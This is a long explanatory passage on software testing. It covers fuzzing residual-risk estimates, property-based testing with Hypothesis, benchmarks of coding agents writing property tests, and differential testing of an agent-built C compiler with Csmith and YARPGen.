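Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, object that a fault's frequency under fuzzing reflects the fuzzer's randomness, not how people use the software. They propose applying the same formula to beta testing, counting users' encounters with defects instead of fuzzer inputs. If beta testers run into defects 500 times and five of those defects appear only once, the estimate is 5/500, or 1%.

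A beta test matches real use better than any test generator could, provided the testers resemble later users. It also needs to record every encounter with a defect automatically, because an ordinary bug tracker lists each defect once, no matter how many people it affected.

The estimate, which the paper calls a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true share of undiscovered bugs averaged 7.7%. But the estimate was below the true value in 43% of the samples, so a developer with a single set of beta reports could easily get an underestimate. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data.

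### When coverage changes the inputs

Coverage-guided fuzzers break the independence premise on purpose, because each input that reaches new code changes the distribution of later inputs.

In one example, the program crashes on one particular eight-byte value and compares the bytes one at a time. At the start, a random value has a one in 2^64 chance of causing the crash. Once the fuzzer's pool contains an input with the first seven bytes correct, a random change to the last byte has a one in 256 chance. A million inputs without a crash before that point would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the chance of a crash, which is far too low for later inputs.

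Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing. A campaign might need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk these estimators report.

With independent inputs, the error goes the other way. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, examine the common case in which each input covers many pieces of code and the tester counts every piece as a separate species. They describe an imaginary program with a rarely visited section about a thousand steps long. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th input enters the rare section, the count jumps to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a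 probability. (Strictly, it estimates the number of new pieces of code that the next input will reach.)

They solve this by counting inputs instead of pieces of code. Only three of the 100 inputs reached anything that no other input reached, so the estimate is 0.03.

They tested this on eight real programs, with AFL++'s coverage guidance turned off to keep the inputs independent. Their method's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's. The difference was extreme for the database SQLite, where the chance of reaching new code fell below one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes. Their method detected this after 7.2 minutes, while Good–Turing took almost six hours.

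Even the better estimate was a loose bound on the risk of a crash, because most new code contains no fault. On four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, its average error was 38 to 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing.

Lee and Böhme then turned coverage guidance back on. One existing estimator gave figures roughly 2,600 times too low on average. Another, which estimates each input in the pool separately, was about 70 times too high, and their modification reduced this to about 33. Part of the remaining error came from inputs that had just joined the pool. The fuzzer had not yet mutated them, so the method had to assume a high chance of discovery.

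Overestimating the risk wastes computer time, but underestimating it may lead someone to release the program too early, so the separate estimates are the safer choice. However, none of these methods can reliably tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten million during an ordinary coverage-guided run.

### The price of the next discovery

Doubling the length of a clean run halves the 3/n bound, but it doesn't double the number of faults found. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines rediscover the same faults in half the time, but that each additional fault found within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

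For example, suppose a program has one fault that occurs on 1 in 1,000 inputs, another on 1 in 10,000, a third on 1 in 100,000, and so on. If a run is long enough to find the first three, finding the fourth would take ten times as many inputs, and finding the fifth a hundred times as many. Ten times as many machines would find the first three in a tenth of the time, but would find only one more fault if they ran for as long as the original run.

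Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by dividing the times from real campaigns by the number of machines. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly, so a real campaign would need more machines than they estimated. The pattern also applies to a fixed set-up. A new harness or input generator can make tests frequently trigger a fault that was almost impossible to reach before, and may well help more than extra machines once discoveries slow down.

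A long period without finding a fault is weak evidence that none remain, because it also happens when the next fault is ten times rarer than the last.

### Very low failure rates

A flight-control program might be required to fail less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years. If one of them fails and the developers correct the fault, the count starts again, because the bound applies only to the version they tested.

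In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument about software that lives depend on. They concluded that testing alone cannot demonstrate such low failure rates. Running the software in a simulator faster than real time shortens the wait, but the result then also depends on how accurately the simulator represents the aircraft and the weather.

The limit depends on how long each trial takes. An image decoder that processes 1,000 files a second can run three billion files in 35 days. If none fail, a tester could show that it fails on fewer than one in a billion files drawn from a stated distribution. Showing the same for a program whose trials each take an hour is impractical.

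People often decide when to stop without any such calculation. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided both, mostly from experience.

Spring (2023) is more sceptical about fuzzing in general. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, he argues that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities, it is unclear what to believe about how many remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring argues that this method fails for vulnerabilities because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the samples are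 not independent.

The first reason is a problem for counting vulnerabilities, but less of one for STADS, which can count paths and estimates the chance of finding a new one. The second reason applies to both, as the work on adaptive bias confirms. Spring's question of how many vulnerabilities there are is also harder to answer. A program with one fault and a program with a thousand can both run for 300 hours without failing if each fault is triggered rarely enough, so you can't tell much about the number of faults from a low failure rate.

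Spring goes further and argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited. He relies on results from the theory of computation which imply that no general method can find every vulnerability in every program. Those results do not show that any particular program has more vulnerabilities to find. He recommends that organisations distribute patches quickly and build systems that can withstand an attack, instead of expecting to remove every flaw in advance. This advice does not depend on vulnerabilities being unlimited.

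### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The failure rate p is the chance of a failure when inputs arrive at random. An attacker who knows one input in the trigger region can use it to cause a failure every time, whatever p is.

In the expense application, changing the account number in the page's address reveals another person's expenses. Perhaps one visit in ten million involves such a change by accident, so a random sample of a million ordinary visits would probably not show the fault. A curious attacker would try the change within minutes. If a program has a backdoor that opens for one 64-bit value, no feasible number of random tests could distinguish it from a program without one, but someone who finds the value by reading the code needs only one attempt.

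Fuzzing does help against an attacker who has to search the same way as the defender, because further bugs get harder for both to find. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. After Google fixes them, an attacker with five million machines and the same fuzzer would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another within a month. An attacker with 250 million machines would find five at most.

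But an attacker can use a different fuzzer, harness or seeds. The GitHub researcher found faults in GStreamer without needing more machines than Google, because he could look in code that the existing harnesses had missed.

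## Property-based testing: a stated rule and generated inputs

Property-based testing detects faults by checking a stated rule, whereas a fuzzer looks for crashes. One such rule is that reading back an exported file must give the same expenses. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis, a Python library, is now the most widely used tool of this kind, according to its developers.

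### The parts of a property test

A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. An input generator, which Hypothesis calls a strategy, produces random inputs. Programmers usually assemble one from ready-made pieces. For example, a generator of expenses might combine a date, an amount and some text. The run budget sets how many inputs the tool tries, typically hundreds or thousands. If an input breaks the property, the tool shrinks it to a simpler input that still fails, much as a fuzzer's minimiser does.

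*Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a function that adds two numbers, with a planted fault that makes it subtract them if the first is above 10,000. The property was that swapping the numbers must not change the result. Hypothesis reported the failing input 10,001 and 1. The first number is the smallest that triggers the fault, and the second can't be 0 because adding 0 and subtracting 0 give the same answer. Seeing 10,001 gives a programmer a good idea of where to look, which two random nine-digit numbers wouldn't.

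The smallest failing input is not always the most helpful. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that reports the pair (0, 0). A programmer might conclude that every pair fails, when the fault appears only if the first number is 0.

### A quicksort that loses numbers

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty version of quicksort, a common way to sort a list. Quicksort takes the first number as the pivot, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and puts the pivot between the two groups. The faulty version collects only numbers strictly smaller or larger than the pivot, so it drops any duplicates of the pivot.

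The test checks two properties. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Suppose the generator produces [3, 1, 3, 2]. The pivot is the first 3, the smaller numbers are 1 and 2, and there are no larger ones, so the function returns [1, 2, 3]. This list is in order but is missing one of the 3s, so the second property fails.

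Shrinking starts by deleting numbers. Without the 1 and the 2, the list is [3, 3], and the function still loses a number. Deleting either 3 would make the test pass, so both stay. The tool then tries smaller values. Changing one 3 would remove the repetition, but changing both gives [0, 0], for which the function returns [0]. This shows a programmer that the function mishandles repeated numbers.

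A test of sortedness alone would never find the fault, however many inputs it ran, because everything the function returns is in order. Lampropoulos, Hicks and Pierce use this property as an introductory example for another testing tool, QuickChick. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. If the test checked only that the output contains the same numbers as the input, a function that returns its input unchanged would pass. For a list of whole numbers, the two properties together allow exactly one answer, and nobody has to work it out in advance.

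### Common kinds of property

De Oliveira and colleagues classified a random sample of 367 property tests from 244 Python projects into nine kinds. The most common kind, at 30%, compares the program with a trusted implementation of the same task, while the other eight need no second program.

A round-trip property holds if applying an operation and then its inverse returns the original input, such as encoding a text and then decoding it. It is short and easy to think of, but it misses mistakes that the two operations share. If the expense application both writes and reads dates with the month first, every date survives the round trip, but the spreadsheet program that opens the file expects the day first and gets the dates wrong.

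An invariant is a property that an operation must leave unchanged or a rule that must always hold. Sorting a list shouldn't change its length, and a price shouldn't be negative. Some invariants concern repetition. For example, tidying a file a second time should change nothing.

Other properties relate two runs of the program. The sine of x equals the sine of π − x, so a tester can compute both and compare them without knowing the correct value. This comparison is stricter than checking that the result lies between −1 and 1, since a wrong value inside that range passes that check but usually fails the comparison.

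Relations between runs can also express some security requirements. SoS-VO's *Combining Property-based Testing and Fuzzing* describes noninterference, the rule that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. To check this in the expense application, a test could have Alice send the same request twice, with different expenses stored in Bob's account each time. If the two pages Alice receives differ, Bob's data has leaked. The test would expose the fault in the page address, as long as the generator sometimes puts Bob's account number in Alice's request.

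Some faults appear only after several steps. Suppose deleting an expense subtracts its original amount from the total, even if the user has since edited that amount. A stateful property test generates random sequences of additions, edits and deletions, and checks after each step that the total equals the sum of the listed expenses. Shrinking then removes the steps that aren't needed to trigger the fault, leaving one addition, one edit and one deletion.

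### How property tests differ from fuzzing

Property-based testing and fuzzing overlap. Goldstein and colleagues interviewed developers at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses property-based testing heavily. In 7 of the 30 interviews, developers described property tests that check only for crashes and similar failures, as fuzzers usually do.

In most cases, though, a property test checks whether a result follows a stated rule, so it can catch the faulty quicksort, which never crashes. Property tests also tend to run less code at once than fuzzers, which more often run complete systems. The Hypothesis developers collected 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories and found that the average test ran about 30 lines of the project's own code, though some tests covered whole programs.

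Jane Street's developers allowed a property test between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds, because they ran it with their ordinary tests, often after every edit. They ran fuzzers for hours or days. If n random inputs all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At 1,000 inputs a second, a 30-second run with no failures therefore puts the rate below about 1 in 10,000, while a 50-millisecond run only puts it below about 6%.

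A developer can check a property for a few seconds during the day and use a tool such as HypoFuzz to fuzz the same property for much longer in the background.

### Getting the generator to reach the fault

With so few inputs, the chance of triggering the fault depends heavily on how often the generator reaches the trigger region. If 1% of its output lies in that region, 200 independent draws hit it with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the share is 0.1%, the chance falls to about 18%, and it takes about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. A programmer can run more inputs or change the generator to produce inputs in that region more often.

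The quicksort fault shows how much the generator can matter. If a generator draws ten numbers uniformly from all 32-bit integers, about one list in 95 million contains a repeated number. If it draws them uniformly from 0 to 9, more than 99.9% of lists contain one. Hypothesis's standard generator for lists of integers produces repeated numbers, so it can find the fault without adjustment.

Many functions accept only certain inputs. Binary search, for instance, needs a sorted list. A generator can supply one by drawing any list and then sorting it. If it instead draws random lists and discards the unsorted ones, almost all the lists that remain will have just a few numbers, because only one in 3.6 million random lists of ten different numbers is in order. The test can then pass without having run on longer lists.

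Generating valid postal addresses or well-formed XML documents takes more work. One Jane Street developer called writing generators for such data the biggest annoyance of the method, and many preferred generators that a tool derives automatically from the data's type. De Oliveira and colleagues found the same difficulty among Python programmers. Of 213 Stack Overflow questions about Hypothesis, 37% were about how to generate data.

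A poor generator is easy to overlook because the test still passes. One developer at Jane Street recalled a bug that reached published code because the generator never produced the case he had in mind. Eleven participants admitted that they didn't think hard enough about whether their tests were effective. Eight looked through examples of generated inputs, and seven added bugs on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, also relies on planted bugs, on the grounds that higher code coverage does not always lead to finding more bugs.

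### Why properties are hard to write

Developers in 16 of the 30 interviews at Jane Street said writing specifications slowed them down. One who maintains the firm's testing tools thought people most often failed because they didn't know what properties to test. Another found it easy to judge whether a particular output looked right but sometimes very difficult to turn that judgement into a rule. Hidden state and contact with outside systems made this harder. Some programs, such as a server with many special cases, seemed to have no neat properties.

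Most of these developers therefore used the method on code where a property was already obvious, such as an encoder with a matching decoder or a complicated data structure with a simple rule about its contents. This suggests that users of coding agents could start with the parts of a program that have a clear rule and leave the rest to other checks.

Ten participants said that property tests had found bugs that other methods missed, and 18 talked about their value in code review. A property is often much shorter than a long list of examples, so a reviewer can quickly see what the author thinks the code should do. That could be especially useful when an agent has written thousands of lines. However, the interviewers research property-based testing themselves, and they found only two participants who described themselves as critical of it.

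Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* argues that writing properties forces programmers to state the assumptions behind their software, which often turn out to be wrong. A test may therefore fail on correct code because the property is wrong.

A more serious problem is a property that cannot fail. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes an air traffic simulator in which aircraft wait by flying an oval pattern over a fixed point. The oval should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turning radius, and the test allowed a 6% deviation. Canedo planted a fault that reduced the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own code at the same wrong speed.

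When Canedo replaced the expected value with one from published flight procedures, the test suite caught 8 more of 46 planted faults without any new inputs. The evidence comes from one system and one author, but anyone reading a property test can check where its expected value comes from.

### How much property tests find

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) compared property tests with ordinary unit tests, which check examples a programmer has chosen. They planted small faults in 40 projects that already had both kinds of test. The average property test found about 50 times as many of these faults as the average unit test.

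Unit tests still found more faults in total, according to Canedo's account of the full results. They found 1,365 of the 1,610 planted faults that the tests caught, while property tests found 467, presumably because the projects had far more unit tests. Only property tests found the other 245, so dropping either kind would have left many faults undetected. The figure of 50 is also a comparison per test, not per hour of work, and a good property may take much longer to write than an example.

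Some of the most effective tests were quite simple. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked whether a collection included an item, or checked the type of a result were over 19 times more effective than other kinds of property test. A programmer who can't think of a clever property may still do well with one of these.

Canedo reports that, of the planted faults that property tests found, 76% appeared within the first 20 inputs and 96% within 350. These figures are weak evidence that 20 inputs are enough, because they leave out faults that the tests never found, and because many planted faults affect such a large share of inputs that 20 inputs will usually trigger them.

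### PBT-Bench: can agents write the tests?

Finding rare faults requires a suitable property and a generator that targets the right inputs. Jing and colleagues built PBT-Bench, published in May 2026, to test whether coding agents can supply both. Its 100 problems, based on 40 Python libraries, contain 365 planted faults.

Only faults that suit the method were accepted. Each fault had to break a documented rule, and a Hypothesis generator had to be able to trigger it without using files, network connections or clocks. The fault had to appear for every input in the trigger region. It also had to be hard to spot by reading the code and leave the library's existing tests passing. These conditions exclude many everyday bugs, such as display problems and faults that depend on the state of a database or the order of network messages.

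Each agent received the faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, and had up to an hour per problem. One set of instructions was to write tests that would fail on the current library and pass after a repair, with no mention of property-based testing. The guided instructions were to write at least five Hypothesis tests, each with 200 inputs, and to work from the documentation instead of looking for a particular bug. They also included a list of common kinds of property.

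To score a test, the researchers ran it on the faulty library, removed one fault and ran it again. The agent got credit for that fault if a test failed before the removal and passed afterwards. A test that simply always failed earned nothing. The researchers ran each of eight models three times under both sets of instructions, and the table gives the average share of faults found:

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance | Change in percentage points |
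|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
| Qwen 3.5-30B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

The guidance helped three models by more than 20 points. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with it, particularly on faults that required sequences of operations, perhaps because the template restricted their search. Jing and colleagues treat both declines only as an indication because they were small relative to the statistical uncertainty.

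The gains may not come entirely from using properties. Without guidance, Sonnet found at least one fault in 98% of problems but every fault in only 43%. With guidance, these figures were 93% and 67%. An instruction to write five separate tests of any kind could produce much of that change. Sonnet's score also varied with the wording of the guided instructions. It was 76.2% with one paraphrase and 84.2% with another, a difference larger than its average gain from guidance.

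Jing and colleagues examined 160 failed attempts from guided runs. In 31% of them, the agent had told Hypothesis to skip the inputs that would have triggered the fault. Sonnet, for example, wrote a test that required two values to be different, but the fault appeared only when they were equal. The same condition would hide the quicksort fault. In another 31%, the generator covered the wrong range. DeepSeek, for example, wrote a text generator that left out control characters. These include line breaks, so the generator would also have missed the fault in the expense application's export.

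Without guidance, agents more often got the rule wrong. In 59% of the failures, the test expected an incorrect result and so failed on the repaired library as well. Another 32% came from tests that used a few fixed examples, none of which triggered the fault.

Using both the guided and unguided instructions seems worthwhile. With guidance, Sonnet found 87% of the faults in at least two of three runs. Adding its unguided tests raised this to 95%, and all the models together reached 99.5%. No model found the remaining two faults. Triggering one required a precise series of changes to a two-way dictionary, and triggering the other required several levels of nesting in a configuration file.

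The 4,800 runs cost $2,288 in total model fees. Guided Sonnet cost the most at $631, or about $2.10 per problem and $0.70 per fault found. Every problem contained planted faults, so finding each fault in ordinary code would probably cost more.

The scores could be too low for some purposes. Jing and colleagues removed problems that both Sonnet and GLM 5.1 had solved completely in a trial run, which made the benchmark harder for those two models. The models date from April 2025 to February 2026, so newer ones may well do better. Some faults also had trigger regions so narrow that even a correct generator might miss them in 200 inputs. The researchers suggest trying 1,000, which would raise the chance of hitting a 0.1% region from 18% to 63%.

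### An agent looking for real bugs

A benchmark with planted faults can't measure how many false alarms an agent would raise on ordinary software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 popular Python packages, including the numerical computing library NumPy, without telling it what was wrong with any of them.

For each module, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties and tested them with Hypothesis. Its instructions allowed only properties backed by strong evidence, such as an explicit claim in the documentation. If a test failed, the agent had to consider whether the property or the generator was wrong before reporting a bug.

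The agent covered 933 modules and produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the 80% of reports that the model had scored highest. They judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. With a sample this small, the true share of valid reports could be between 42% and 70%. The share among all 984 reports is probably lower, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

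The run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. If 56% of the reports were valid, each valid bug cost $9.93, and each bug worth reporting cost $17. These figures don't include the reviewers' time. At ten minutes per report, one person would need 164 hours to review them all, more than the agents' total running time of 137 hours.

Ranking the reports can save much of this work. Maaz and colleagues wrote a more detailed scoring guide and had the model regrade every report. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth sending to maintainers. A developer with little time could read only these, at the risk of missing valid bugs ranked lower.

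The researchers reported five bugs themselves, and maintainers accepted patches for three. A NumPy function sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that allows only positive values. A function in a package for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary into pieces but returned the first piece repeatedly. The property that exposed this bug was that the pieces, put back together, should equal the original. A third function produced a colour code without its closing bracket.

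Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested whether the date always falls on a Sunday and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended, because one of its options gives dates in the older Julian calendar, though they agreed this was confusing. The agent also reported that an object in the web library Requests didn't behave like a dictionary, although its name and code suggested it should. A maintainer had already told someone in 2022 that it wasn't meant to.

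## Comparison with a second implementation: the case of Claude's C compiler

Instead of writing a property, a tester can compare the answers of two programs that do the same job, which is called differential testing. It works particularly well for compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can execute. No short rule describes the correct translation of every C program, but C has several independently written compilers, and they ought to agree.

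Compilers can also contain latent faults that cause miscompilation, in which the compiler accepts a correct program but, without warning, produces instructions that do something else. A programmer who sees the wrong result will probably look for the mistake in their own code.

### Csmith and YARPGen

John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah built two tools that write random C programs for such comparisons. The older one is Csmith, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe how it works:

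1. Csmith writes a random program that ends by combining the final values of its variables into a single number, which it prints.
2. A script compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation settings.
3. The script runs the results and compares the printed numbers.
4. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the majority suggests which.

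In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, many of them in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

YARPGen tracks every variable's value as it writes a program, and this effectively gives the program's expected output. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr reported over 220 further bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (2020), although other random generators had already tested such compilers heavily.

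### When the comparison fails

The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and a compiler may do anything with them. Yang and colleagues mention compilers that treat x + 1 > x as always true, even though the same compilers make the largest integer plus 1 equal to the smallest. Two correct compilers can therefore disagree about such a program, and a tester who reports the difference as a bug raises a false alarm.

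The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and much of the work in both Csmith and YARPGen goes into avoiding them. Csmith wraps risky arithmetic in safety checks, while YARPGen replaces it, for example by writing +x where −x would overflow. Decimal arithmetic causes a milder form of the problem, because compilers may legitimately round differently. Livinskii and colleagues allowed a small difference in decimal results, so their tests miss errors smaller than that.

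Comparing two implementations also misses faults they share. Knight and Leveson had earlier found many such faults among programs written separately to the same specification. Yang and colleagues, however, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, perhaps because compilers differ so much in how they represent a program internally. This is less reassuring for code written by agents, because a model that writes both an export routine and a second version for comparison may well misread the request in the same way twice.

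Most new applications have no second implementation. Sometimes an older version, or the same program run with different settings, can stand in for one. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) compared settings in the compiler that prepares machine-learning models for Google's TPU chips. Google already tries many settings every day to find the fastest, so the team added a check that each setting gives nearly the same result as the default. The check added almost no extra work, but it can't detect a fault that affects every setting equally.

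### A compiler that passed its tests

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports a cost of just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could build a working Linux kernel and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite.

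Carlini put most of his effort into the tests because he thought agents would solve the wrong problem unless the verifier was nearly perfect. When the agents got stuck on the kernel, he used GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then broke, Claude's compiler had mishandled one or more of the files it compiled.

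The agents therefore had a good oracle, but they used it on existing software. When someone tried randomly generated programs, Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, according to GitHub results cited by Regehr (2026). At those rates, finding the first miscompilation would take an average of about seven Csmith programs or about 20 YARPGen programs.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues had run a million Csmith programs through older versions of GCC and LLVM. The eleven GCC versions produced wrong code for between 0.005% and 0.043% of the programs. Nine of the ten LLVM versions stayed below 1%, while the other reached 7.5%. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but 14% is very high.

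The faults were latent only with respect to the programs that Carlini's agents had been using. On Csmith's programs they were common.

### Eleven repairs

Regehr set up a loop that tested Claude's compiler on random programs generated by YARPGen. Whenever the compiler miscompiled a program, he used an automatic reducer to shrink the program to a few lines. He then gave the short version to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the bug and write a regression test. He offered no other guidance, though Codex could consult GCC and LLVM.

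One of the shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. It should print 1,119,164,001, but Claude's compiler got it wrong. A fault that Codex repaired shows how such a division can fail. The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647, and the largest unsigned one is about twice that. The compiler had a fast method of division that works only for values in the signed range, and it wrongly treated many unsigned values as if they were in that range. Small numbers divide correctly, so a person who tried 10 / 3 or even 1,000,000 / 3 would not notice the fault.

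Ten of the 11 repaired faults involved confusion between signed and unsigned numbers or between different widths. In the other, the compiler merged a comparison with a later branch even if the program had loaded an unrelated value in between. Regehr describes most of the bugs as what you'd expect from someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

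Codex made one serious mistake when it changed the compiler in response to a faulty test program. The reducer had produced a program with undefined behaviour, so there was no compiler bug to fix. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. Livinskii and colleagues run several checking tools during reduction to catch such programs. These checks matter more when an agent acts on the alarms, because a false alarm can lead it to damage correct code.

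Regehr did not study the successful repairs, so he can't say whether they are good beyond seeming to work. Repairs would probably go less smoothly in a mature compiler. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) describes a benchmark of 334 reproducible bugs in the part of LLVM that transforms and optimises programs. The share that leading models truly resolved was consistently below 21%.

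### What the clean runs support

After the eleventh repair, YARPGen ran overnight on about 200,000 programs without finding a miscompilation. If those programs were independent draws, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below 1.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The rate before the repairs was about 5,000 in 100,000.

Regehr then ran Csmith overnight, also with around 200,000 programs, and again found no failures. This is arguably better evidence than the YARPGen result, because all 11 repairs came from YARPGen's programs and Codex could not have fitted them to Csmith's. The compiler's failure rate on Csmith's programs fell from about 14% to below 1.5 in 100,000. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised for its original tests that no modest set of repairs would make it work more generally.

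The bound applies only to the kinds of program the tools generate. The 2011 version of Csmith left out strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and memory allocation, among other things, although later versions may cover some of these. The published version of YARPGen generated no function calls or pointer arithmetic, and only limited loops.

Both tools also generate only valid programs, so they can't test whether a C compiler rejects the many invalid programs it should. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found that Claude's compiler accepted arithmetic on whole data structures and repeated declarations of the same name, both of which are errors in C. Finding such faults requires deliberately invalid programs, and a free collection of them already exists.

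Comparing outputs also doesn't reveal slow code. Carlini reports that the compiler produces less efficient code with all optimisations on than GCC does with all of them off. This weak optimisation also made the compiler easier to get right, since most of the bugs that random testing finds in production compilers are in their optimisers.

A generator eventually stops finding bugs in any compiler. Livinskii and colleagues attribute this to the generator's biases, because a different generator can usually find many more. Chopra, Li and colleagues (2026) note that GCC and LLVM still contain many undiscovered bugs after more than a decade of such testing.

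### Eleven faults or thirty-four

In an essay later the same month, Regehr refers to 34 "nasty miscompilation bugs" that remained after the compiler passed the torture suite, but his first post lists 11 repairs. He doesn't explain the difference, which might come from further fuzzing or a different way of counting, so neither figure should be read as the total. Either figure shows that the test suites had missed many bugs.

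Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had these bugs if Csmith and YARPGen had been part of its development. Another C compiler written by agents, jcc, offers a partial test of this. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jcc was built for $44 in model fees, with Csmith among the checks. On a fixed set of 100 Csmith programs, an early version handled 61 correctly, miscompiled six and failed to compile 29. The other four ran too long under both jcc and the reference compiler. After repairs, 93 passed and seven ran too long under both compilers. A later version gave the same result.

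The agents could use Csmith's findings to make repairs, and the repairs lasted. But the final tests reused the 100 programs that had guided those repairs, so the results are much weaker evidence than Regehr's overnight runs. Even 93 new programs without a miscompilation would only put the failure rate below about 3%.

### Running programs or reading code

Regehr still had to pass each failure from one tool to the next. By May 2026, agents could do most of that work too. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) gives an unusually direct comparison between fuzzing compilers and having agents read their source code. In January, Lebar, who has worked on compilers for a decade, spent a few weeks with Codex on a fuzzer for part of LLVM, and they found five bugs.

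In May he used a newer model to fuzz ptxas, NVIDIA's closed-source compiler for graphics chips. He never looked at the fuzzer's code. The agents chose which instructions to test, reduced each failing program, and changed the fuzzer after each discovery so it would not keep finding the same bug. Within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and about 80 a week later, though several may share a cause. A similar fuzzer for LLVM's AMD graphics code found bugs at roughly the same rate.

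When the fuzzers slowed down, Lebar had Claude run 50 agents at a time to read LLVM's source code and look for mistakes.

| | Fuzzing | Agents reading source code |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40 failing programs in three days, later hours per new bug | One bug report every four minutes for AMD code, almost two a minute for x86 |
| Cost | About $1,000 for a few days at pay-per-use prices | Over $10,000 in a few hours |
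| Evidence | A program that visibly gives the wrong result | An agent's judgement, which is sometimes wrong |
| Severity | Higher on average | Lower on average |

The reading agents reported hundreds of plausible bugs, at perhaps tens of dollars each. Lebar had examined only about 30 when he wrote the article. One alarming bug among them made LLVM sometimes split an atomic store into two ordinary ones. An atomic store writes a value in a single step, so that code running at the same time never sees it half-written. Lebar estimated that the split would corrupt data 1% of the time and otherwise do no harm. A fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding this bug.

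Lebar concludes that, with enough money, he wouldn't bother with fuzzing again. That may be right for an expert who can tell a real compiler bug from a mistaken report, but someone still has to check hundreds of reports. A failing program from a fuzzer takes much less expertise to assess, provided it contains no undefined behaviour, because anyone can run it and see the wrong answer. Finding bugs by reading also requires the source code, at least for now, so Lebar could only fuzz ptxas. Four days after publication, he added that a newer model had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth, with very large uncertainty.

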